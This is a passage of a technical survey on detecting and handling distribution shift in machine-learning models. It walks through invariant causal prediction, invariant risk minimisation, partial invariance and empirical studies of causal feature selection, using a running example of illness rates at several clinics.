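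The 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues on testing deployed models relies more on direct records of what the software did. When a table join fails, for instance, the system can store a flag for each affected row, and counting these flags distinguishes the fault from a real fall in customer activity. Other records show how old a stored summary was when the model used it, or which version of a calculation produced a feature.

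They use these records to reproduce the fault in old labelled cases. If a join failed for half of the new rows, they blank out the same columns in half of the old ones. They then reweight the old cases to reflect changes in the population, using only features the fault did not affect. Running the model on these cases estimates its current performance without new labels. Running it again with one fault left out estimates how much repairing that fault would improve performance.

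This approach allows faults and population changes to occur together, so it does not require changes to be sparse. It assumes that the unaffected features capture the change in the population. If the activity data is out of date, reweighting by age and country can reflect a new mix of customers, but not a fall in activity among customers of the same age and country. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, modelling faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from repairs. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault.

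## The view that stable relations across environments are what to monitor

Most of the methods so far compare one source with one target. A group of hospitals may instead have labelled records from many clinics and years, which show what stayed the same while other things changed. On this view, a system should base its predictions on an invariant relation and treat a break in that relation as the sign of a problem. But checking whether P(Y|X) has changed requires labels, and a relation may have been stable only because nothing has disturbed it yet.

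### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed an algorithm that uses invariance to find the direct causes of a label. The distribution of Y given its direct causes is Y's own mechanism, so it stays the same when an environment changes any other mechanism. The algorithm, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

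1. For every set S of features, including the empty set, test whether P(Y|X_S) is the same in all environments.
2. Keep each set that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the features that belong to every set kept.

In the earlier example, 20% of people with the risk factor and 5% of people without it are ill. A third of patients at clinic A and two thirds at clinic B have the risk factor. Clinic C has the same mix of patients as A, but pollen has raised the symptom's frequency among patients who are not ill from 20% to 40%. The table shows the percentage of patients who are ill in each group.

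| Feature set | Group | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | All patients | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Risk factor | With the risk factor | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Symptom | With the symptom | 31 | 41 | 18 |
| Both | With the risk factor and the symptom | 50 | 50 | 33 |

Only the risk factor gives the same figures everywhere (the figure for people without it is always 5%). The algorithm therefore reports the risk factor as a cause and leaves out the symptom.

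If S* is the true set of direct causes and Ŝ is the reported set, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee follows from the invariance of S*. The test keeps an invariant set with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it keeps S*, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Although the algorithm may test thousands of sets, the guarantee depends only on the right decision about S*. The guarantee is one-sided, because the intersection may leave out true causes. With a single environment the intersection is empty, because the empty set then passes the test.

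The user does not need to know which variables each environment changed. The main assumptions are that no environment changes Y's own mechanism and that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The user can also create environments by splitting a single dataset, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. If Y is an illness, for example, and patients are split by one of its symptoms, the illness will be more common in one group at every level of risk, even though no mechanism differs.

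Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of getting a degree. The 13 attributes formed 8,192 possible sets, and 1,565 of these passed the test for invariance, so there was clearly more than one invariant relation. The researchers singled out a pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree.

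### Several invariant sets

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, explains why this is normal. Once a set contains all the direct causes of Y, adding a variable that is not an effect of Y changes nothing. If age affects the illness only through the risk factor, then P(illness | risk factor, age) is as stable as P(illness | risk factor). Patel proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent of Y and no descendant of Y (a descendant is a direct or indirect effect), provided that the environments meet two conditions:

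- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the relation to Y differs between some two environments.
- Parent activation: for every set that lacks a parent of Y, the relation to Y differs between some two environments.

The parents are then the unique minimal invariant set, meaning that every other invariant set contains them. In the example, clinic B supplies parent activation. Without clinic B, the overall rate of illness is 10% at both remaining clinics, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the algorithm reports nothing. Clinic C supplies descendant activation. Without clinic C, the set containing the risk factor and the symptom passes.

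As Patel states the conditions, parent activation alone makes the parents minimal, because it excludes every set that is missing at least one parent. Descendant activation removes the larger sets that include effects. The conditions come close to restating the conclusion, and Patel acknowledges that they do not derive from weaker facts about the graph. They are useful for showing which kind of variety was missing when the method fails.

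A hospital that had data only from clinics A and B would probably prefer the set with the symptom, because it gives a chance of illness as high as 50%, while the risk factor alone never gives more than 20%. Both relations hold in those two clinics, but the one with the symptom fails in the first pollen season. Even the relation with the risk factor, which holds in all three clinics, lasts only until something changes how the illness arises. Past invariance is evidence only about the kinds of change that have already happened and the kinds of patient that the environments share.

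Invariance is difficult to test. Patel simulated data in which the true parents were invariant by construction, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected them in 5% of runs. Two natural tests rejected them in 49% and 100% of runs with linear mechanisms. The test that Patel adopted rejected them in 6% to 9% of runs, depending on the mechanism, but detected an added descendant only 28% of the time. Large differences between environments make invariance informative, but they also make it easy to mistake a change in the inputs for a change in P(Y|X). A monitor that tests for invariance may therefore raise an alarm when P(Y|X) has not changed.

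### When the answer is empty

The algorithm can return an empty answer for different reasons. If the hospital has only clinics A and C, the empty set passes because the illness is equally common at both. No cause can be identified from these data, but nothing has gone wrong. Sets with no feature in common can also all pass, such as when two features carry nearly the same information.

Now suppose that at clinic D the illness is twice as common in both groups, at 40% with the risk factor and 10% without it. Then 20% of all patients are ill, as are 50% of those with the symptom and 73% of those with both the symptom and the risk factor. Every set fails the comparison with clinic A. The method's software flags this case separately, according to its manual, Meinshausen's *Invariant Causal Prediction* (2019). If even the best-fitting set has a p-value below a cut-off (1% by default), the software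 rejects the whole model because its assumptions seem violated.

The flag does not show which assumption failed. The mechanism of the illness may have changed at clinic D, for example because a virus became more infectious. Or the mechanism may be the same, and more people at clinic D may have been exposed to the virus. Suppose that only exposed people can fall ill, and that 80% of them do if they have the risk factor and 20% if they do not. If a quarter of people were exposed at clinics A to C and half at clinic D, the rates of illness with and without the risk factor would be 20% and 5% at the first three clinics and 40% and 10% at clinic D. The hospital's records would be identical under either explanation. If the hospital also recorded exposure, the set of exposure and risk factor would pass at every clinic. A regression of the wrong form can also make every set fail when no mechanism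 has changed.

Y's mechanism can also change without every set failing. Suppose the rates of illness rise by half from those at clinic A, to 30% and 7.5%, while the share of patients with the risk factor falls from a third to a ninth. The overall rate of illness stays at 10%, and the rate among patients with the symptom stays at 31%. The empty set and the symptom therefore both pass, and only the sets that include the true cause fail. The answer is empty, but the software raises no flag because some sets passed. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, when a set is wrongly accepted, another accepted set contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. This keeps effects of Y out of the answer, but it doesn't reveal that the mechanism changed.

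They also suggest a version for cases where Y's mechanism may have changed in at most V environments. A set now passes if it is invariant after leaving out some V environments. With clinics A to D and V = 1, only the risk factor passes, and only when the analyst leaves out clinic D, which suggests the change happened there. This version again assumes that change is sparse, but across environments instead of mechanisms. With two clinics and V = 1, every set would pass, since only one clinic would remain and there would be no other to compare it with.

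An experiment on yeast suggests that a method should refuse to answer when no set fits. Peters and colleagues used the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains, each lacking one gene, to predict which genes influence which. They made no prediction for a gene unless some set had a p-value above 0.1. Of the eight predicted effects that they could check against deletions held out from the analysis, six (75%) were right, compared with 9.2% expected from guessing. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.01, nine of 21 checkable predictions were right.

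### Learning an invariant representation

Searching through sets of features makes little sense for photographs, where the features are pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the invariant features instead. Their example is a classifier that recognises cows by green pasture, and so fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference is a clue that pasture is not part of being a cow, but pooling and shuffling the pictures would remove that clue.

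Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier on top of it is the best possible in every environment. That is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here Φ gives the prediction itself, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

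In one of their examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance s, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best predictor within each environment relies mostly on the effect, with a weight of 0.91 on X₂ in the first and 0.95 in the second. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the penalty in an environment is zero when

$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0$$

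With one environment, a curve of weights satisfies the equation. For it to hold at both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The loss is lower at a = 1, which is the causal predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the method needs more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, it needs more than 100 environments. They found that two were often enough in practice. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models.

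The penalty is also much weaker than the invariance it stands for. With squared error, it is zero in an environment whenever

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\Phi(X))\,\Phi(X)\big]=0$$

This is a single average over all cases, so errors can cancel. Suppose a model gives half the patients a 20% chance of illness and the other half 40%. Those figures are right at one clinic, but at another the true rates are 40% and 30%, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The errors there are +0.2 and −0.1. Multiplied by their predictions of 0.2 and 0.4, they cancel, so the penalty is zero at both clinics. The loss term discourages such a model, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the two terms together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

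Later work criticized the method. According to Patel, the penalty does not necessarily capture the intended invariance, and the method performs worse outside the conditions assumed for it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines the first problem, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) examines the second. Patel adds that the method's gains over ordinary training are often not reproducible.

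Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a causal explanation for such mixed results. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour, a misleading rotation, or both. The colour's correlation with the label varied between environments, while the rotation varied independently of the label. The table gives percentage accuracy in a new environment. The last row shows their own method, whose constraint depends on what is known about how each attribute relates to the label.

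| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| Constraint chosen from the causal graph | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

Some methods require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. Others require this within each label, and invariant risk minimisation requires the label to have the same distribution given the representation. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single requirement of this kind is right for every shift. When an illness spreads, for example, a monitor has to be based on the stability of P(symptom | illness) rather than P(illness | symptom).

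### Marking the edges that may change

If the right invariance depends on the causal graph, one can start from the graph, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do. They ask the user to draw it and mark as unstable every edge whose strength or mechanism may vary. They prove that P(Y|Z) is stable if Y's mechanism is stable and no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge. A path is active if, given the variables in Z, it carries statistical association. In the pneumonia example, the unstable edge runs from asthma to intensive care, and adding intensive care to the model's inputs blocks the path through that edge.

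Disabling an unstable edge by choosing inputs can mean dropping every input. Another of their examples is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and from features of image style, such as text and orientation. Style depends on the hospital department, which nobody recorded, and departments differ in their preferences. In a graph of this form, including either input opens a path through the unstable edge, so the only stable choice is P(Y), which gives every patient the same chance of pneumonia.

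Subbaswamy and colleagues describe two finer tools. The first computes the distribution under a hypothetical intervention on style, which deletes all the edges into style and lets the model keep using the X-ray. The second computes a counterfactual, the value a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different, and can delete a single edge. Each tool keeps more of the stable information than the one before. However, an unstable model can do better on average than a stable one when shifts are small.

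The graph approach needs no data from the target and can work with a single source, but someone has to know which edges may vary. If labelled data later reveal a change in a relation that the graph implies is stable, then either an edge marked as stable has shifted or the graph is wrong.

Data from several environments can also help to find the causal graph. When several causal explanations produce the same distribution, more data from that distribution cannot tell them apart (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*), but variation between environments can. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. The theorem requires that the functions in the causal model are jointly invertible and stay the same across environments,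 and that there are no cycles, hidden common causes or selection.

This method of learning the graph also requires the noise of every variable to change its distribution between environments. That is almost the opposite of sparse change, where few things move and a shift is easiest to locate. The paper reports tests only on synthetic data, but it shows that a user can detect from the data when some noise terms have not shifted.

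### When the label's mechanism changes too

All these methods give up or fail if the label's own mechanism changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require only part of the relation to stay the same. They look for features x for which the chance of label y in environment e has the form

$$P_e(Y=y\,|\,x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big)$$

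The function ρ is the same in every environment, so a system can estimate it from labelled data collected in past environments. The function ψ may change, but it does not involve the label, so the system can estimate it from unlabelled inputs in the new environment.

In their main example, ψ is the average value of an effect of Y whose own mechanism is stable. At the clinics, x is the risk factor and ψ is the share of patients with the symptom at each level of risk. The earlier label-shift calculation, applied within each risk group, then gives

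$$P_e(\text{ill}\,|\,x)=\frac{\psi_e(x)-0.20}{0.60}$$

At clinic D, 44% of patients with the risk factor and 26% of those without it have the symptom. The formula correctly gives illness rates of 40% and 10% for the two groups, although the hospital has no diagnoses from clinic D and no feature set was invariant there. With more than two labels, the method needs more such effects. Goddard and Xiang use two in the version with three labels.

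The calculation assumes that the symptom's mechanism is stable. Pollen had changed that mechanism at clinic C, where 48% and 42% of the two groups have the symptom. The formula gives illness rates of 47% and 37% there, but the true rates are 20% and 5%. The hospital could have learned not to use this symptom from labelled records from A and C, because the symptom's frequency among the well differs between those clinics, but not from records from A and B alone. Partial invariance therefore has the same weakness as full invariance, but it assumes that the mechanism of one of the label's effects is stable, rather than the mechanism of the label itself. That assumption may be safer when a disease is spreading.

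Goddard and Xiang point out that their condition is weaker than sparse joint shift because it requires only an average to be stable, rather than a whole distribution. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus in which researchers can intervene on one component at a time.

### Checking a new clinic without labels

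Finding and testing an invariant P(Y|X_S) requires labels from at least two environments, and checking it in a new environment requires labels from that one too. Without those labels, we can never tell from the inputs alone that the old relation no longer holds, as with covariate shift.

The hospital can still check whether the new patients resemble those for whom it tested the relation. If it records symptoms, it can also check, as described earlier, whether each symptom is as common as before at each level of risk and whether all the symptoms imply the same prevalence.

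A predictor that uses only the label's direct causes remains valid under every change except one to the mechanism that produces the label, and monitoring its inputs cannot detect that change. It may therefore be worth recording the symptom for the monitor, even if the predictor doesn't use it.

The hospital can detect more with a few labels. If it had diagnoses for about 35 patients with the risk factor, it would have an 80% chance of noticing that their rate of illness had doubled from 20% to 40%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

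## Do real shifts behave as the causal assumptions say?

A hospital that leaves the symptom out of its predictor accepts lower accuracy now to make the predictor more stable under later shifts. This helps only if those shifts change the link between illness and symptom while the causes of the illness still produce it in the same way. Whether real shifts are like that matters both for the claim that causal features predict better after a shift and for the claim that a causal description identifies which shifts a system can detect. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

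### Causal features on 16 tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares sets of features on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. Each dataset covers several domains. In the diabetes dataset, the domains are racial groups.

They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. They classed a feature as anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they classed four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal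 features also included obesity, diet and exercise, which a diagnosis can change. Six features were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model, tuned them on the training domains, and measured their accuracy in those domains and in a new one. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training and new domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those that used only the causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

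Using only causal features did not reduce the accuracy that models lost in the new domain. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features. It was smaller with the causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model's accuracy was stable because it had learned almost nothing and predicted the more common label for everyone.

The results for anti-causal features fit the theory least well. In the five tasks that had them, these features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

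Methods that look for invariance did not help either. Neither invariant risk minimisation nor its relatives beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of eight tasks. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm, which infers causes from conditional independence, listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

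Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they also tested other selections. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set of features. The exception was a task about whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where every subset that did better left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is surely a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support causal selection. These checks deal well with one misplaced feature but less well with several. The 25 features in the diabetes task, for example, have over 33 million subsets, and a sample of 500 could easily miss the true set of causes.

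Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They think advocates of causal methods now have to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. They add that this would hardly surprise social scientists. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved results in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

They also suggest an explanation. If domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all, so one should approximate it using every available feature. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they depend on the label, as when the spread of the illness changed which of the clinic's two rules was better.

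### Mild shifts

According to the theory, a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when changes to the features can be arbitrarily large, but another predictor may have a smaller error after a moderate change.

At clinic A, a third of patients have the risk factor. A predictor that uses only the risk factor has a Brier score of 0.085 there, however much pollen there is. A predictor that also uses the symptom scores 0.068 when 20% of healthy patients have the symptom. If pollen raises that rate to 30%, the score worsens to 0.076. The two predictors score the same only when the rate reaches about 40%, as at clinic C, so even a change that large gives little reason to drop the symptom.

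In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, too, causal features did better only after a strong shift. On clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ordinary training only when a misleading correlation was extreme. The ordinary model then relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that the advantage of such methods in synthetic experiments did not reliably carry over to real benchmarks, and conjecture that misleading correlations do less damage in practice. If so, the 16 tasks provide little evidence about strong shifts, though they do suggest that such shifts are uncommon in data like these.

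Some studies report better results for causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features using an approximate causal graph as a guide, and reports that it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance on census data when the state or year changed. In two of the three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations did worse than the raw features. This is evidence against careless feature-building, and using a causal graph as a loose guide is a much weaker use of causality than discarding every variable that isn't a cause. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only variables it identifies as direct causes. Trained on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under, it was also accurate for older ones. But a split by age guarantees only that the mix of patients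 changes, and may not change the relations that a causal model avoids using.

### Missing causes

Another reply is that the datasets lack many of the label's causes. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden causes shared by the inputs and the label in particular. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all differ, even though the joint distribution of inputs and labels under any given policy is the same everywhere.

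They repeated the comparison of feature sets on eight datasets. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Features | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 |

Nearly all the improvement in new domains came from adding features that may well be causes. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and with a neural network they lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. This is consistent with the conservative selection having left out important causes, although some of the arguably causal features are also effects of the label.

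Reddy and colleagues also treat the presence of all four kinds of change in their datasets as a sign of hidden common causes. That inference is weaker because several mechanisms changing at once could produce the same statistics.

In their simulation, the outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a hidden cause differed so much between environments that a regression on the pooled data found the opposite trend. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the upward trend. Adding a variable that reflected the hidden cause improved predictions further.

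### How much of the loss comes from P(Y|X)

With labels from both domains, researchers can estimate how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from new inputs and how much from a new relation between inputs and labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this with a common distribution of inputs, c, that gives weight only to inputs found in both domains, since P(Y|X) cannot be compared anywhere else. If R_s(x) and R_t(x) are the model's error rates at input x in source and target, then

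$$\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]=\big(\mathbb{E}_c[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_c[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_c[R_s]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_c[R_t]\big)$$

The middle term changes only the relation, so it is the part due to P(Y|X). The outer terms change only the inputs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They looked at 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, more than half of the drop came from changes in P(Y|X), though they give the figure as 80% in their introduction. The table shows the seven examples they examined most closely.

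| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
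| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, within California, because changes in P(X) dominated none of their natural shifts between places. The figures describe shifts that seriously harmed performance, mostly between places, so they do not show how a model's performance changes over time in one place. The table includes only one shift of that kind, and most of its loss comes from changes in P(X).

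The same research group later enlarged the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025). Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common, and methods designed for robustness still did no better than ordinary ones.

These measurements are strong evidence against covariate shift as a default assumption for tabular data, but much weaker evidence against stable or sparse mechanisms. In the earlier example of a spreading illness, only the prevalence changed, yet about three quarters of the loss for the rule that calls nobody ill came from P(Y|X).

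A missing variable can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues trained an income model on Californians and found that the chance of a high income differed most in Puerto Rico for college-educated people in business and education. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, points out that such jobs depend on language, which was missing from the model's data, and that the two places have different official languages. Adding language to the Californian training data improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico. Part of the apparent change in P(Y|X) was therefore a difference in the languages people spoke, which would have shown up in X if it had been recorded.

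*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests models on 7,650 pairs of places, also attributes such changes in tabular data to missing variables and hidden common causes.

### Many small changes at once

When variables are missing, a few changes can look like many. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) considers the possibility that there really are many. In its model, numerous small random influences make each event slightly more or less likely. No part of the joint distribution has to stay fixed, so there may be no invariant relation to find and no single mechanism responsible for the shift.

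Their evidence comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues, which they treat as 44 environments. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they calculated how strongly the two genes vary together in each tissue and compared the results between tissues. With brain cortex as the target, the differences roughly followed the bell curve that the model predicts. For some pairs of tissues, the values also rose and fell together, as they should if random influences are partly shared. But tissues are an odd stand-in for a hospital that changes over time, and a good fit across random pairs of genes does not rule out a few large changes elsewhere.

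They also trained income models on Californian data and gradually added data from Puerto Rico. This eventually increased the error of ordinary training for most other states, and importance weighting did not prevent the increase. Error stayed low with their own method, which gives each source a single weight, chosen so that the mixture matches the new state's occupations. This further suggests that covariate shift is a poor assumption for these data.

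Dense change would make shifts harder to locate but in one respect easier to assess. Because the random influences affect everything alike, the movement of the inputs reveals the likely size of the change in P(Y|X). Let τ be the typical change in the average of an input feature, measured in standard deviations. For a group A in which a share p is ill, the model gives

$$\text{typical change in } p \approx \tau\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{P(A)}}$$

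If many unrelated features have typically moved by 0.05 standard deviations, the 20% illness rate among the third of patients with the risk factor has typically moved by about 3.5 percentage points, up or down. This inference contradicts the independence of mechanisms, which implies that changes in the causes do not indicate how much the illness rate has changed. The inference also fails for a pure concept shift, such as the new definition of sepsis.

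### Choosing features from unlabelled inputs

If missing causes make some non-causal features useful, a system might decide in each new environment whether to trust them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose a method for this. They start from the reason that invariance breaks down. Let C be the recorded causes of the label and U the unrecorded ones. In environment e,

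$$P_e(Y|C)=\sum_u P(Y|C,u)\,P_e(u|C)$$

P(Y|C) can change even if the mechanism P(Y|C,U) does not, as with the unrecorded exposure at clinic D. When it does, a predictor that uses all the recorded causes and nothing else is unstable too.

In their main example, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, and only C₂ of the two causes is recorded. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, has no effect on Y but serves as a proxy for the unrecorded C₁. The causes and noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error of two linear predictors fitted before any change.

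| What changes | Mean of X | Variance of X | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 4 | 0 | 7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C₁ gains noise of variance 4 | 0 | 7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy limits the damage when C₁ changes but does harm when X itself becomes noisy. Zuo and Wang's method uses labeled environments to learn to tell these cases apart. It fits one predictor for each set of features on the pooled data and records each predictor's error in each environment. It then learns a rule relating these errors to summaries of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations. In a new environment, it computes the summaries, which requires no labels, and applies the rule to choose or average the predictors. The proxy must have been disrupted in some of the training environments,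 or the method cannot learn when to drop it.

The changes in the last two rows of the table both raise the variance of X from 3 to 7 and produce exactly the same input distribution, but X should be kept in one case and dropped in the other. No rule based only on unlabelled inputs can be right for both. Zuo and Wang prove that, in linear models, the means and covariances of the inputs are enough to choose correctly if changes that have the same effect on the inputs also have the same effect on the label. The variance of X can therefore guide the choice if we know that only X can become noisy, but not if C₁ might too.

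The gains on real data were modest. In one test, the method predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set, so it predicted the overall average and had an error of 47.4. The best result, 30.4, came from a model that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary.

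The other test predicted income in US states. The error fell only from 0.617 to 0.614, which is less than the variation between groups of states. The fully flexible model did about as well, but when the researchers replaced its learned summary of each state with simple fixed statistics, its error rose to 24.1 in Alaska, which was unlike any training state. The error there was 0.89 for the feature-choosing method and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

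### Which shifts are visible

Nastl and Hardt's results count against choosing features for their causal role, at least in common tabular data. They also weaken the case for Butler and colleagues' advice to favour stable predictors in healthcare. But Nastl and Hardt did not test any monitors, and they measured every loss of accuracy with labels from the new domain, so their results don't show whether a causal graph correctly predicts which changes will be visible in the inputs. A feature caused by the label can be worth including in a predictor and also be the only input that changes when the label's mechanism does.

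The earlier comparisons of semi-supervised learning are more directly relevant to visibility because they tested whether inputs carry information about P(Y|X), but they involved no shift. The matching changes in Zuo and Wang's example are shifts. Their simulations confirmed the causal analysis's prediction that the method cannot do as well as the better fixed predictor under both changes. However, they built the data to follow the graph, so the result tests the reasoning but not whether real shifts match it.

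The natural datasets cannot settle this question because nobody recorded which mechanisms had changed. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from changes in P(Y|X), but an epidemic, a missing variable or a new definition could each produce such a change. A direct test would need changes with a known origin and date. Butler and colleagues mention software updates that alter medical images, and more sensitive diagnostic tools that move patients whose health has not changed into a different disease stage. For a scanner update, a causal description predicts that the images will change but the rate of illness will not. For a new definition of sepsis, it predicts that the recorded rate of sepsis will change but patients' measurements will not, provided doctors go on treating and testing patients as before.

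## Can a changed world be told from an inadequate model?

The Californian income model was inadequate because it lacked a variable, and it improved in Puerto Rico once its data included language. Other models are inadequate because they have the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Either fault can make an unchanged mechanism look changed. A wrong form can often be detected in data the system already has, but a missing variable may go unnoticed until it shifts.

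### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² exactly, and that a system fits a line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the slope is

$$\frac{E[x^3]-E[x]\,E[x^2]}{E[x^2]-E[x]^2}=\frac{1/4-1/6}{1/3-1/4}=1$$

If high values then become more common, so that x has density 2x, the slope becomes

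$$\frac{2/5-1/3}{1/2-4/9}=1.2$$

The best-fitting line has moved from y = x − 0.17 to y = 1.2x − 0.30, but y is still x². Only P(X) has changed, so this is a covariate shift. A system that refits its line and treats the new slope as a change in P(Y|X) would wrongly report concept shift. The window-by-window regressions of Barboza and colleagues could lead to the same mistake.

Tracking the old line's errors would not reveal the change here. Their average is zero and their average squared error is 0.0056 under both distributions, although the best new line would reduce the average squared error to 0.0033.

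In other cases the error rises steeply. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study classes of predictors in which at least one is within ε of the truth at every input. They prove that least squares, even with unlimited data, may pick a different predictor whose squared error on the target distribution is close to Cε², where C is the largest ratio of target to source density.

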